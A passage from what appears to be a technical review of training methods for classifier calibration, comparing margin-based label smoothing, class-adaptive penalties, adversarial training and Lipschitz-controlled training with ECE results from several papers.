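where $n$ is the number of predictions, $a_i$ is 1 if prediction $i$ is right and 0 if it is wrong, and the kernel $k$ gives more weight to pairs with similar confidence. Consider five predictions with a confidence of 0.8. Each right answer contributes a difference of +0.2 and each wrong one −0.8, so with four right and one wrong the differences cancel and the error is zero. This cancellation depends on products between examples, so no sum of separate penalties can reproduce it.

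MDCA, which Park and colleagues describe as a differentiable version of ECE, instead takes the absolute difference, for each class, between the mean predicted probability in a batch and the share of the batch that belongs to the class. It uses labels, but having these differences equal zero is a much weaker condition than calibration. In the two noisy clusters described earlier, the network was 99 per cent confident and right 80 per cent of the time. If the clusters are equally large, each class has a mean probability of one half and makes up half of the labels, so MDCA is zero apart from chance variation, although the ECE is 0.19.

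Using correctness did not give these objectives an advantage in practice. Park and colleagues report the following ECEs in per cent for a ResNet-50.

| Loss | CIFAR-10 | Tiny-ImageNet | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 5.85 | 3.73 | 9.10 |
| With MMCE | 3.10 | 5.15 | 8.75 |
| With MDCA | 6.86 | 2.77 | 7.45 |
| Label smoothing | 2.79 | 3.17 | 2.33 |

A likely reason is that these objectives measure correctness on the training data. Mukhoti and colleagues observed that a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 classified its whole training set correctly by epoch 300. From then on, every $a_i$ is 1, and the MMCE is lowest when every confidence is also 1. Minimising it then raises confidence, as minimising cross-entropy does, and does not correct overconfidence on new images. On CIFAR-100, their ResNet-50 trained with MMCE still had an ECE of 15.3 per cent and needed a temperature of 1.8. Label smoothing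 lowers confidence even when the network fits the training set perfectly. This helps if the network will be less accurate on new data, but the amount of smoothing has to be tuned.

Held-out data, which both SMART and AR-AdaLS use to compare confidence with correctness, avoids this problem because the network still makes mistakes on it.

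## Penalising only logit distances above a threshold

Label smoothing keeps pushing on the logits however close together they already are. Liu and colleagues therefore proposed margin-based label smoothing, or MbLS, which ignores a logit distance until it exceeds a threshold $m$:

$$\text{cross-entropy} + \lambda \sum_k \max(0,\; d_k - m)$$

Here $d_k$ is how far the logit of class $k$ lies below the largest logit, and $\lambda$ is a weight, fixed at 0.1 in the paper. With $m = 0$, this is the linear penalty from the previous section. The "margin" in the method's name is $m$, a difference between logits.

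Liu and colleagues' published code averages the penalty over classes instead of summing it. The penalty therefore applies an upward force of $\lambda/K$ to each logit whose distance from the top logit exceeds the threshold, and pushes the top logit down with the sum of those forces.

Suppose a network with ten classes gives the correct class a logit of 9, one other class 5 and the remaining eight 0. The table shows the gradients for $m = 6$ and $\lambda = 0.1$. A positive gradient means a training step lowers the logit.

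| Logit | Distance | Cross-entropy alone | Penalty without threshold | MbLS penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct class, 9 | 0 | −0.019 | +0.09 | +0.08 |
| Rival, 5 | 4 | +0.018 | −0.01 | 0 |
| Each other class, 0 | 9 | +0.0001 | −0.01 | −0.01 |

Without a threshold, the penalty also raises the rival's logit, which is already fairly close to the top one. The MbLS penalty acts only on the top logit and the logits of the eight distant classes, so only cross-entropy affects the rival's logit. For the cat picture, with distances of 2 and 3, the MbLS penalty is zero because neither distance exceeds the threshold.

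### Where confidence levels off

If no logit distance exceeds $m$, every wrong class keeps some probability, and confidence has a ceiling:

$$\hat p \;\le\; \frac{1}{1+(K-1)e^{-m}}$$

A network reaches the ceiling when all the wrong classes lie exactly $m$ below the top. The ceiling is 0.978 for CIFAR-10, with ten classes and $m = 6$, and 0.991 for Tiny-ImageNet, with 200 classes and $m = 10$.

The logit distance stops growing at the threshold only if the penalty is stronger there than cross-entropy. For a correctly classified image with equal wrong logits, cross-entropy pushes the distance up with force $1-\hat p$ and the averaged penalty pushes it down with force $\lambda(K-1)/K$, as in the earlier calculation for label smoothing.

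| Classes | Threshold | Ceiling | Cross-entropy's force at the threshold | Penalty's force beyond it | Confidence levels off at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 0.978 | 0.022 | 0.090 | 0.978 |
| 200 | 10 | 0.991 | 0.009 | 0.100 | 0.991 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.957 | 0.043 | 0.100 | 0.957 |
| 10 | 3 | 0.691 | 0.309 | 0.090 | 0.910 |

In the first three rows, the penalty is at least twice as strong as cross-entropy, so the gap stops growing at $m$. In the last row, cross-entropy is stronger at the threshold, so the gap keeps growing until the two balance at ln 91, or about 4.5. With ten classes, every threshold from zero to about 4.5 therefore gives the same confidence of 0.91.

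Summing over classes instead of averaging would not move the resting point for $m = 6$ or $m = 10$, because the penalty is strong enough either way. Without a threshold, summing over ten classes would make all the logits equal, because the penalty would have a force of 0.9, the strongest that cross-entropy can exert.

### The experiments

Liu and colleagues trained ResNets on photographs and a smaller convolutional network on the newsgroup texts. The table gives the ECE in per cent. The last two columns, from their appendix, show the effect of temperature scaling.

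| Dataset and network | Cross-entropy | Penalty without threshold | MbLS | Cross-entropy, scaled | MbLS, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 3.73 | 2.50 | 1.64 | 1.86 | 1.64 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-101 | 4.97 | 1.89 | 1.62 | 2.01 | 1.62 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 5.85 | 3.72 | 1.16 | 2.34 | 1.16 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-101 | 5.74 | 3.07 | 1.38 | 2.51 | 1.13 |
| CUB-200-2011, ResNet-101 | 6.75 | 5.11 | 2.78 | 2.00 | 1.72 |
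| 20 Newsgroups | 22.75 | – | 5.40 | 3.01 | 2.09 |

MbLS had a lower ECE than both cross-entropy and the penalty without a threshold in every row. But the penalty without a threshold had a weight of only 0.05 in these runs, compared with 0.1 for MbLS. When its weight was also 0.1, its ECE on Tiny-ImageNet was 7.70 per cent, so the threshold matters.

On CIFAR-10, part of the gain over cross-entropy comes from accuracy. The ResNet-50 trained with cross-entropy misclassified 6.8 per cent of the test images, compared with 4.75 per cent for MbLS. Overconfidence can't exceed the error rate, so a network as accurate as the MbLS one would have had an ECE of at most 4.75 per cent even if it were fully confident.

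The CIFAR-10 result also depends on how predictions are binned. When each bin holds the same number of predictions, the calibration error of the MbLS ResNet-50 rises from 1.16 to 3.18 per cent, slightly worse than the confidence penalty's 2.99 per cent. This is probably because most confidences lie just below the ceiling, in the top bin of ordinary ECE, where overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel. Bins with equal counts split these predictions up, so less of the error can cancel.

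The gains were smaller in image segmentation, where the network labels every pixel. On the PASCAL VOC photographs, MbLS reduced the ECE from 8.26 to 7.94 per cent with a ResNet-50 backbone and from 8.94 to 7.93 per cent with a ResNet-34. On vision transformers, MbLS reached an ECE of 0.39 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 1.26 per cent on Tiny-ImageNet, compared with 1.39 and 2.37 per cent for label smoothing.

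Liu and colleagues also varied the threshold. Small values made calibration worse, which they attribute to aggressive gradients. The levelling-off calculation suggests a simpler reason for CIFAR-10: a small threshold holds confidence near 91 per cent on training images, while accuracy on new images is about 95 per cent. Large values gradually weaken the method. At $m = 20$, the ECE was 3.05 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 2.99 per cent on Tiny-ImageNet. Label smoothing had a lower ECE on CIFAR-10, 2.79 per cent, although Liu and colleagues write that even a poorly chosen threshold beats the earlier losses.

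### How much temperature scaling recovers

Fitting a single temperature after ordinary training removes much of the difference. On the bird photographs, scaled cross-entropy had an ECE of 2.00 per cent and scaled MbLS 1.72. With 5,794 test pictures, that difference is too small to mean much. Liu and colleagues used no validation set for the birds, so it is unclear which pictures they used to fit the temperature. MbLS without scaling did worse than scaled cross-entropy on the birds (2.78 per cent against 2.00) and the newsgroups (5.40 against 3.01), although they write that it does better in all cases.

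Park and colleagues got similar results. On Tiny-ImageNet, their scaled ResNet-50 had an ECE of 1.63 per cent, compared with 1.64 per cent for MbLS. On ImageNet, scaling was clearly better, with an ECE of 1.86 per cent compared with 4.07 per cent for MbLS.

Cross-entropy on test data can show whether the probabilities became more informative, which ECE can't. *Neighborhood Smoothing for Calibration* (Horowitz and Gal, 2026) uses it to compare eight training methods, including its own, all tuned by cross-entropy on validation data. The table gives each method's test cross-entropy; lower is better.

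| Dataset and network | Ordinary training | MbLS | Ordinary training, scaled | MbLS, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 0.207 | 0.223 | 0.186 | 0.221 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 0.197 | 0.179 | 0.158 | 0.171 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 0.878 | 0.861 | 0.849 | 0.856 |
| CIFAR-100, Wide ResNet | 0.879 | 0.821 | 0.807 | 0.817 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 1.470 | 1.429 | 1.442 | 1.421 |
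| 20 Newsgroups | 0.813 | 0.631 | 0.731 | 0.632 |

Before scaling, MbLS was better than ordinary training in all but one row. After scaling, ordinary training was better in all four CIFAR rows, although some of these differences are within the variation between runs. Scaling narrowed the range of ECEs across all eight methods on CIFAR from 2.2–6.3 per cent to 0.5–1.1 per cent. On CIFAR, then, MbLS seems mostly to make a correction during training that a single temperature can make afterwards. But on the newsgroup texts, a little over half of its advantage remained after scaling.

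### One threshold for easy and hard inputs

MbLS applies the same $m$ to every picture, however likely the prediction is to be right. The overconfident network for the two noisy clusters had a logit gap of 4.6, so with $m = 6$ the penalty is zero and its 19 points of overconfidence remain. If a ten-class network is right 99.9 per cent of the time on very easy pictures, the confidence ceiling of 0.978 makes it underconfident on them.

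MbLS should help with the easily attacked pictures that Qin and colleagues found to be the most overconfident, even though those pictures had lower confidence than the rest and a penalty on large logit distances might miss them. The penalty acts on training pictures, and a fully trained network has large logit distances on nearly all of those. In a related method with a threshold of 10, Park and colleagues found that the penalty was inactive for only about 5 per cent of Tiny-ImageNet training samples. Once the training logits reach the threshold, enlarging all the logits further no longer lowers the loss, which should also restrain confidence on new pictures near the boundary, much as a temperature would.

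### Weights for each class

Liu, Rony and colleagues (2022), in *Class Adaptive Network Calibration*, object that MbLS also uses the same penalty weight for every example and class, although some classes are harder or rarer than others. Ideally, each combination of training example and class would have its own weight. For the 1,464 training images of PASCAL VOC, where every pixel is an example, that would require 5.5 billion weights. Their method, CALS, therefore learns one weight per class and keeps the same threshold for all classes.

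CALS uses the augmented Lagrangian method, a standard technique for optimisation with constraints, which raises a penalty's weight while its constraint is violated and lowers it otherwise. After each epoch, the weight $\lambda_k$ of class $k$ becomes the validation average of

$$\max\Bigl(0,\; \lambda_k + \rho_k\Bigl(\frac{d_k}{m} - 1\Bigr)\Bigr)$$

where $\rho_k$ sets the size of the adjustment. Suppose the weight is 0.5, $\rho_k$ is 1 and $m$ is 10. If the class's logit lies 12 below the top on every validation picture, the weight rises to 0.7. If it lies 8 below, the weight falls to 0.3. The algorithm increases $\rho_k$ when a class stays beyond the threshold without improving.

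With this update, CALS enforces the limit on logit distances more exactly than MbLS does. The update uses held-out images but not their labels, so CALS, unlike AR-AdaLS, never compares confidence with accuracy. It still worked well in the experiments. SwinV2-T is a vision transformer, and the values are again ECE in per cent.

| Dataset and network | Cross-entropy | Label smoothing | MbLS | CALS |
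|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 3.73 | 3.17 | 1.64 | 1.54 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 9.19 | 2.57 | 4.44 | 1.46 |
| ImageNet, SwinV2-T | 9.95 | 7.32 | 1.95 | 1.61 |
| ImageNet-LT, ResNet-50 | 28.12 | 10.46 | 6.16 | 2.15 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 22.75 | 8.07 | 5.40 | 2.04 |

The largest gain on photographs was on ImageNet-LT, whose classes have between 5 and 1,280 training pictures. This supports using separate class weights. On ordinary ImageNet, MbLS did worse than label smoothing with the ResNet-50 but much better with the transformer. Both MbLS and CALS used a threshold of 10 there, taken from earlier experiments, so MbLS might have done better with another value.

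*Class and Region-Adaptive Constraints for Network Calibration* (2024) extends the idea to segmentation, with a learned weight for each combination of class and image region. *FedLAS* instead balances cross-entropy and the MbLS penalty separately for each example.

### A penalty that grows with the excess

Adaptive and conditional label smoothing (ACLS), by Park and colleagues, keeps the threshold but makes the penalty quadratic. The push on a distant class is 0.01 times its distance beyond the threshold, and the push on the top logit is 0.1 times the lowest logit's distance beyond the threshold. If the lowest logit is 16 below the top and the threshold is 10, the downward push on the top logit is 0.6. Under the averaged MbLS penalty, that push is at most 0.1.

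The top logit appears in every logit distance, so each class beyond the MbLS threshold contributes to its gradient. In the ten-class example above, the contribution is +0.08, about four times the size of cross-entropy's −0.019. Park and colleagues omit this contribution in part of their argument for ACLS. They give the MbLS gradient for the top logit as that of cross-entropy alone, and mistakenly conclude that MbLS doesn't directly reduce the confidence of the predicted class.

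ACLS mainly changes the strength of the penalty's gradient when logit distances are far above the threshold. Near the threshold, the gradient is almost zero, so distances settle slightly above it. With ten classes, a threshold of 6 and equal wrong logits, confidence levels off at about 0.982 instead of 0.978.

The gain over MbLS was small on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-50, where the ECE fell from 1.16 to 1.12 per cent, but larger on Tiny-ImageNet (1.64 to 1.05) and ImageNet (4.07 to 1.02). Tiny-ImageNet leaves little room for further progress, because even a perfectly calibrated network would have an ECE of roughly 1 per cent on its 10,000 test images by chance. A training step can also lower the top logit so far that another class overtakes it, which Park and colleagues saw for 0.29 per cent of samples in the last epoch. When they removed the force on the top logit but kept the one on the distant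 classes, accuracy fell from about 65 to 56 per cent.

### Medical images and vision-language models

Murugesan and colleagues applied MbLS to five medical segmentation datasets. It had the lowest ECE on two of them, heart scans (0.061) and prostate scans (0.232), though 0.232 is still poor. The focal loss had a lower ECE than MbLS on a set of brain scans (0.020 against 0.050) and on abdominal scans, and the confidence penalty had a lower ECE on brain tumours. MbLS outlined the organs and tumours more accurately than the focal loss on all five datasets, so its advantage there is that it combines decent calibration with good segmentation.

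Another limit of MbLS appears in vision-language models, which learn from captioned pictures and classify a picture by comparing it with a text prompt for each class. Prompt tuning adapts these models to a new task by adjusting the prompts and leaving the rest of the network fixed. *MVC-Bench* (Sharifdeen, Ahamed and colleagues, 2026) tested calibration methods on such models with medical images. For one version of CLIP, tuned to grade diabetic eye disease, the average ECE was 4.44 per cent without MbLS and 4.45 per cent with it.

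The model was underconfident, and for most pictures the correct class's logit exceeded the others by an average of 1 or less. A penalty that starts at a large logit distance has almost no effect in that range, and MbLS has no term that widens distances that are too small. Sharifdeen and colleagues therefore reward a larger average distance between the correct class's logit and the others, and penalise variation in that distance. This lowered the ECE to 3.43 per cent and gave a lower ECE than ordinary prompt tuning in 10 of 12 settings. In the other two, both with tissue images, the models were already overconfident and the ECE rose, in one case from 7.0 to 9.9 per cent.

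One model can need larger logit distances for some classes and smaller ones for others. According to *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2026), prompt tuning shrinks the gaps between logits for the classes it trains on, which causes underconfidence, and widens them for new classes, which causes overconfidence. An upper limit on logit distances would suit only the new classes, which are absent from the training data.

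Liu and colleagues did not test MbLS on shifted data, where the test images differ systematically from the training images, and they list this as a limitation. In *MVC-Bench*, Sharifdeen and colleagues included such tests, with images from other clinics and cameras. They ranked seven approaches, including MbLS, by ECE on familiar data and again on shifted data. The correlation between the two rankings averaged −0.06 across 30 comparisons and was never significantly positive, so good calibration on familiar data did not indicate which method would do best after a shift.

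### What the threshold does to robust margins

MbLS limits the logit gap $g$ from above but doesn't limit the network's Lipschitz constant $L$, so it doesn't guarantee a robust margin. The certified radius, $g/(\sqrt2 L)$, is large only when $g$ is large relative to $L$. If MbLS holds the gap at 6, the certified radius is 4.2 for a network with $L = 1$ and 0.042 for one with $L = 100$, and the penalty is zero in both cases. Lipschitz-margin training instead requires the correct class to lead by a minimum amount that grows with $L$.

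The two earlier networks with logit differences of $2x_1$ and $2x_1 + 10x_2$ have the same logit distances throughout the data, and therefore the same MbLS penalty, but very different robust margins.

A network can also satisfy the limit by scaling all its logits down, which leaves every robust margin unchanged. In practice, though, training with the penalty probably moves the decision boundary, since Beck and colleagues showed that logit penalties change the direction of a linear classifier's weights. That could make margins larger or smaller. Liu and colleagues measured accuracy and calibration but not attack distances, so their results don't show which happens.

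Keeping logit distances near a fixed value could leave the logits almost flat around the training images, with a steep change further away. Gradients would then be small where an attack starts, so the attack may overstate the distance to the decision boundary. A fair comparison of robustness margins would need several attacks on networks with similar accuracy, trained with and without the threshold.

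## Does training for robustness improve calibration?

If networks tend to be overconfident on easily attacked images, training that enlarges robust margins might also improve calibration. The definitions don't guarantee this, and experimental results are mixed. Some adversarially trained networks are better calibrated than ordinary ones, but many are badly underconfident, and a few are even more overconfident.

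### What adversarial training should do to confidence

Adversarial training is the standard way to make a network robust. It trains on the most damaging perturbed version of each picture instead of the picture itself:

$$\min_w\; \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} \mathcal{L}\bigl(f(x+\delta; w),\, y\bigr)\Bigr]$$

Here $w$ stands for the network's weights and $\mathcal{L}$ for the cross-entropy. The projected gradient descent (PGD) attack approximates the inner maximum. It starts near the picture, takes several small steps in the direction that raises the loss, and moves the perturbation back inside the radius $\varepsilon$ whenever a step leaves it. A normal training step then updates the weights using the perturbed pictures and their correct labels.

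Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, argue that this should make a network underconfident. They consider two classes, A and B, and unlimited data. At some input, the true probability of A is $z$ and the network's probability is $\alpha$. An attacker who knows the label can lower the probability of the correct class by $\beta$. The expected loss is then

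$$-z\ln(\alpha-\beta) - (1-z)\ln(1-\alpha-\beta)$$

and it is lowest at

$$\alpha = z - \beta(2z-1)$$

With $z = 0.9$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the best $\alpha$ is 0.82, so the network is underconfident by 8 percentage points on clean images. The formula equals $(1-2\beta)z + 2\beta\cdot\tfrac12$, the confidence that ordinary training would converge to with label smoothing of $2\beta$. In this simple model, adversarial training therefore has the same effect on clean confidence as label smoothing, and a stronger attack corresponds to more smoothing.

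The derivation treats $\beta$ as fixed, although a real network can learn to reduce it. It also assumes unlimited data, which rules out the usual source of overconfidence, memorising individual labels.

### Conflicting measurements

The largest body of evidence comes from the public collection of robust networks described in *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020). Most of its CIFAR-10 networks trained against $\ell_\infty$ perturbations had a best temperature below 1, so they were underconfident, as expected from Ledda and colleagues' argument. Their ECE averaged 21 per cent, compared with 4 per cent for an ordinary network. Temperature scaling removed most, but not all, of this difference.

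One network in the collection had an ECE of 70 per cent. It was probably the one that normalises both the features and the last layer's weights, which limits how far apart the logits can be. In *Robust Models are less Over-Confident*, Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues (2022) found that this design had unusually low confidence with or without adversarial training, so the architecture is a likelier cause of the high ECE than the training.

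Most networks trained against $\ell_2$ perturbations were again underconfident and worse calibrated than the ordinary network, but one had an ECE of 1.41 per cent, compared with 3.71 per cent for the ordinary network. This advantage disappeared once each network used its best temperature.

Adversarial training changes calibration less when the perturbations are small. *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* (2021) trained ResNet-18 networks with a smaller perturbation radius than usual, and the networks' ECE on clean CIFAR-10 images rose by only about one point. Chiron and colleagues, by contrast, found that adversarial training made a ResNet-18 considerably more overconfident.

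| Comparison on clean CIFAR-10 pictures | ECE, ordinary training | ECE, adversarial training | Direction after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| *RobustBench*, $\ell_\infty$ networks, average | 4% | 21% | mostly underconfident |
| *RobustBench*, one $\ell_2$ network | 3.71% | 1.41% | underconfident |
| *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions*, small $\ell_2$ radius | 2.9% | 3.7% | not given |
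| Same paper, small $\ell_\infty$ radius | 2.9% | 3.9% | not given |
| Chiron and colleagues | 4.72% | 7.67% | overconfident |

### Lower confidence and better calibration

The title of Grabinski and colleagues' paper seems to contradict the last row. They took 71 robust networks from the RobustBench collection and compared each with a network of the same architecture trained without adversarial examples or extra data. The robust networks were consistently less overconfident, but on a different measure from the one used so far. They define overconfidence as the average confidence of wrong predictions, and underconfidence as how far the confidence of correct predictions falls below 100% on average.

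A perfectly calibrated network can score badly on this measure. If every prediction has a confidence of 0.8 and 80 per cent are right, the ECE is zero but the overconfidence score is 0.8. Lowering every confidence to 0.5 would improve the score to 0.5 but raise the ECE to 0.3. So the result shows that robust networks are less confident when they are wrong, but they could be either well calibrated or badly underconfident. Grabinski and colleagues note that robust networks are not always better calibrated on clean data.

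They also report a mean ECE of 0.19 for the robust CIFAR-10 networks and 0.67 for the ordinary ones. The 0.19 is close to the RobustBench average, but the 0.67 can't be an ordinary ECE. Most of the ordinary networks were right about 95 per cent of the time, so overconfidence could contribute at most about 0.05. The rest would have to come from severe underconfidence, yet these networks gave high confidences. Their general formula for ECE also covers the largest error in any confidence bin, which could reach 0.67, so they may have reported that instead. In any case, the figures are weak evidence that adversarial training improves calibration on clean images.

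Chiron and colleagues' results are easier to interpret because they include accuracy and a signed error, which add up to the mean confidence.

| Training | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Excess confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.95% | 97.65% | 4.70 points |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 86.99% | 94.62% | 7.63 points |

Adversarial training lowered the network's confidence by 3 points here, but accuracy fell by 6 points, so the network became more overconfident even though it was less confident. This removes much of the apparent conflict with Grabinski and colleagues.

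It doesn't explain why most RobustBench networks were underconfident, since they had lost accuracy too. The length of training may matter. Chiron and colleagues trained for 200 epochs with PGD and 100 without it, whereas many leading RobustBench entries use early stopping, extra data or averaged weights, which can all limit overfitting. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019) point out in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* that adversarial training pushes the network towards high confidence in the correct class everywhere within the radius. A network that can't yet fit the attacked training pictures has low confidence, as in Ledda and colleagues' model. Once it fits them, cross-entropy keeps enlarging the logits, just as it does on clean pictures.

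*Soften to Defend* (2024) gives some support to this explanation. Adversarial training produced a lower ECE on clean images than ordinary training, but the ECE on attacked images rose quickly as training went on. A more direct test would be to save a network at intervals during adversarial training and measure its signed error on clean test images at each point.

Perturbation size probably matters too. In Ledda and colleagues' formula, a weaker attack causes less underconfidence, which fits the minor changes at small radii. Croce and colleagues found that robust networks had much smaller local Lipschitz constants than an ordinary network with the same architecture. That smoothness limits their confidence near the decision boundary. The norm could also matter, but Chiron and colleagues don't state which one they trained with.

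Apart from the ordinary network, the only overconfident networks in RobustBench were those trained to maximise the robust margin itself, instead of to resist perturbations of a fixed size. Training directly for larger margins therefore did not cure overconfidence in these networks, although there were only two such methods.

### Corrupted and unfamiliar pictures

Adversarial training seems to help calibration more when the test images differ from the training images. *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* reports that it reduced the ECE on CIFAR-10-C, the corrupted version of CIFAR-10, from 16.6 per cent to 10.5 per cent with $\ell_2$ perturbations and 10.8 per cent with $\ell_\infty$ perturbations. Ordinary networks are strongly overconfident on such images, so a method that lowers confidence has more overconfidence to correct. Robust networks can also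 be more accurate on corrupted images, which reduces overconfidence at a given level of confidence.

The benefit isn't uniform. Grabinski and colleagues found that when a corruption changed a picture's colours, as fog, brightness, contrast and saturation do, confidence was a worse guide to errors in robust networks than in ordinary ones. Croce and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 networks on pictures from three other datasets, and those trained against $\ell_\infty$ perturbations were generally worse than ordinary networks at separating familiar from unfamiliar pictures by confidence. Uniformly low confidence doesn't help with that task, which requires lower confidence on unfamiliar pictures than on familiar ones.

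### Teaching low confidence on attacked pictures

In Stutz and colleagues' confidence-calibrated adversarial training (CCAT), the network learns to become less confident as the perturbation grows, rather than to give the correct answer on every perturbed picture. A system can then reject attacked pictures because the network's confidence on them is low.

During training, half of each batch consists of clean pictures with ordinary labels. For the other half, an attack looks for the perturbation that gives any wrong class the highest confidence. The target for the perturbed picture is a mixture of the correct label and equal probabilities for all $K$ classes:

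$$\tilde y = \lambda\, y + (1-\lambda)\,\frac1K, \qquad \lambda = \Bigl(1-\min\Bigl(1, \frac{\|\delta\|_\infty}{\varepsilon}\Bigr)\Bigr)^{\rho}$$

Here $y$ is the label that assigns probability 1 to the correct class, and the exponent $\rho$ sets how quickly the target flattens as the perturbation grows. With $\rho = 10$ and ten classes, the target for the correct class falls from 1 on the clean picture to 0.41 at a tenth of the radius and 0.10 at half the radius, where the target distribution is almost exactly uniform. This is label smoothing that depends on the size of the perturbation, whereas AR-AdaLS smooths the label of each clean picture according to how easy the picture is to attack.

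Stutz and colleagues illustrate the advantage with two points from different classes, a distance $\varepsilon$ apart. The perturbed versions of each point include the other, so ordinary adversarial training trains the classifier to give both labels to each point, and its best classifier always predicts the more common class. If the rarer class makes up 30 per cent of the data, the error is 30 per cent. CCAT can classify both points correctly if $\lambda$ is small enough at distance $\varepsilon$, because the targets for the perturbed points are then nearly uniform and conflict little with the clean labels.

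To use CCAT for rejection, Stutz and colleagues set the confidence threshold so that at least 99 per cent of correctly classified clean pictures pass. An attack then succeeds only if the network misclassifies the picture with confidence above the threshold. This kind of robustness differs from a large robust margin because a small perturbation may still change the predicted class, as long as the new prediction has low confidence.

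The method's name refers to confidence on perturbed images, and its calibration on clean images is unimpressive. Qin and colleagues included it in their comparison of Wide ResNets.

| Training | ECE on CIFAR-10 | ECE on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.49% | 6.11% |
| CCAT | 2.37% | 7.95% |
| Ordinary, with temperature scaling | 0.80% | 4.26% |

On CIFAR-10, the difference between CCAT and ordinary training was about as large as the variation between runs. On CIFAR-100, CCAT was clearly worse. This is probably because the clean half of each batch still has targets of 1 and 0, so cross-entropy keeps pushing confidence on those pictures towards 1. The uniform targets apply only to attacked pictures very close to the training pictures, and a new test picture rarely resembles one of those.

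### Penalising fragile margins

CalMO, short for Calibration with Margin Objective, follows from the theorem that bounds the ECE by the worst-case true-class margin. Morosini and colleagues argue that ordinary training produces large margins that can collapse after a small perturbation. Their objective adds two terms to the cross-entropy:

$$\text{cross-entropy} + \lambda_r\, D_{KL}\bigl(\hat p(x)\,\|\,\hat p(x_{\text{adv}})\bigr) + \lambda_s\, \|\nabla_x m(x,y)\|_2^2$$

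The consistency term, with weight $\lambda_r$, measures the divergence between the network's probabilities for the clean picture $x$ and its attacked version $x_{\text{adv}}$. If a two-class network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on the clean picture and 0.5 on the attacked one, the divergence is 0.37. The paper uses $\lambda_r = 0.5$, so this adds 0.18 to the loss.

The smoothness term, weighted by $\lambda_s$, penalises a true-class margin that changes steeply with the input, because a small perturbation could then change the predicted class even if the margin is large.

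Morosini and colleagues trained a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with four optimizers, using each term alone and then both together. They fixed the terms' weights at $\lambda_r = 0.5$ and $\lambda_s = 0.01$ without tuning them.

| Optimizer | ECE, cross-entropy | ECE, smoothness only | ECE, consistency only | ECE, both (CalMO) | Accuracy, cross-entropy to CalMO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 0.081 | 0.053 | 0.062 | 0.056 | 75.2% to 80.1% |
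| AdamW | 0.061 | 0.047 | 0.039 | 0.045 | 80.7% to 83.2% |
| Muon | 0.065 | 0.046 | 0.052 | 0.019 | 80.3% to 81.7% |
| SAM | 0.020 | 0.016 | 0.021 | 0.017 | 85.0% to 85.2% |

CalMO had a lower ECE than cross-entropy with every optimizer, but combining its smoothness and consistency terms was best only with Muon. Smoothness alone was at least as good as the combination with SGD and SAM, and consistency alone had the lowest ECE with AdamW. With SAM, the fall in ECE from 0.020 to 0.017 is smaller than the standard deviation of 0.005 between runs.

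Higher accuracy also explains part of the improvement with SGD, because fewer errors limit how overconfident a network can be. The error rate fell by 4.9 points and the ECE by 2.5 points. Muon's result is harder to explain this way, since the error rate fell by only 1.4 points but the ECE fell by 4.6.

The experiment does not show that larger robust margins caused these gains. Halving every logit leaves all robust margins unchanged, but it divides the smoothness term by four and usually reduces the consistency term. Both terms therefore reward smaller logits, which lower confidence much as a higher temperature would. Comparing CalMO with ordinary training after temperature scaling would help separate the two effects, but Morosini and colleagues' main comparison does not include that baseline. Measuring the robust margins before and after would also help.

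The training was also short, at 10,000 steps (about 26 passes through the data), and the accuracies of 75 to 85 per cent are low for CIFAR-10. Morosini and colleagues report that longer training with cross-entropy did not close the gap, because performance peaked well before the last step. It is still unknown whether CalMO helps more accurate networks. The attack was mild, too. Its three steps of 2/255 from the clean image could change any pixel by at most 6/255, although the stated radius was 8/255.

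### Adjusting the Lipschitz constant until the temperature is 1

Chiron and colleagues' Lipschitz Scaling Training, or LiST, controls both robustness and calibration by setting a bound on how fast the network's logits can change. This bound is the product of limits on each layer's Lipschitz constant. A tight bound keeps the logits close together and makes the network underconfident, while a loose one has little effect and leaves it overconfident, like an ordinary network. At some bound in between, the best temperature should be 1.

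LiST finds this point during training. After each epoch, it fits a temperature $T$ on held-out data and updates the Lipschitz limit:

$$L \;\leftarrow\; \frac{L}{T}$$

A fitted temperature of 1.25 means the network is overconfident, so a limit of 40 falls to 32. A temperature of 0.8 would raise the limit from 40 to 50. This update restricts what the network can learn in the next epoch, whereas ordinary temperature scaling leaves robust margins unchanged.

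Chiron and colleagues prove that a limit with a best temperature of 1 exists if the best temperature varies continuously with the limit and is below 1 for some tight limit and above 1 for some looser one. They don't prove that there is only one such limit, but on CIFAR-10, four starting values from 0.01 to 10 all led to a limit of about 35. Spread equally over the network's 18 layers, that allows each layer to stretch distances by up to about 22 per cent.

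Calibrating a finished network would not have revealed this value, because a looser limit during training lets the network learn a different and more accurate function. The best temperature for the network trained with $L = 1$ is about 0.54, which might suggest a limit of 1/0.54, or about 1.85, much lower than the right limit.

Once the limit stabilizes, LiST fixes it and trains for another 100 epochs on all the data, including the part it had held out. The table compares LiST with networks trained at fixed limits. Accuracy under attack is measured with AutoAttack, a standard group of attacks, for $\ell_2$ perturbations up to 0.5. Certified accuracy is the share of pictures that the network classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least 36/255, or about 0.14. The two columns use different radii, so they aren't directly comparable.

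| Training | Accuracy | ECE | Signed error | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial (PGD) | 87.0% | 7.67% | +7.63 | 61.9% | – |
| $L = 1$ | 63.1% | 23.02% | −23.02 | 47.5% | 55.9% |
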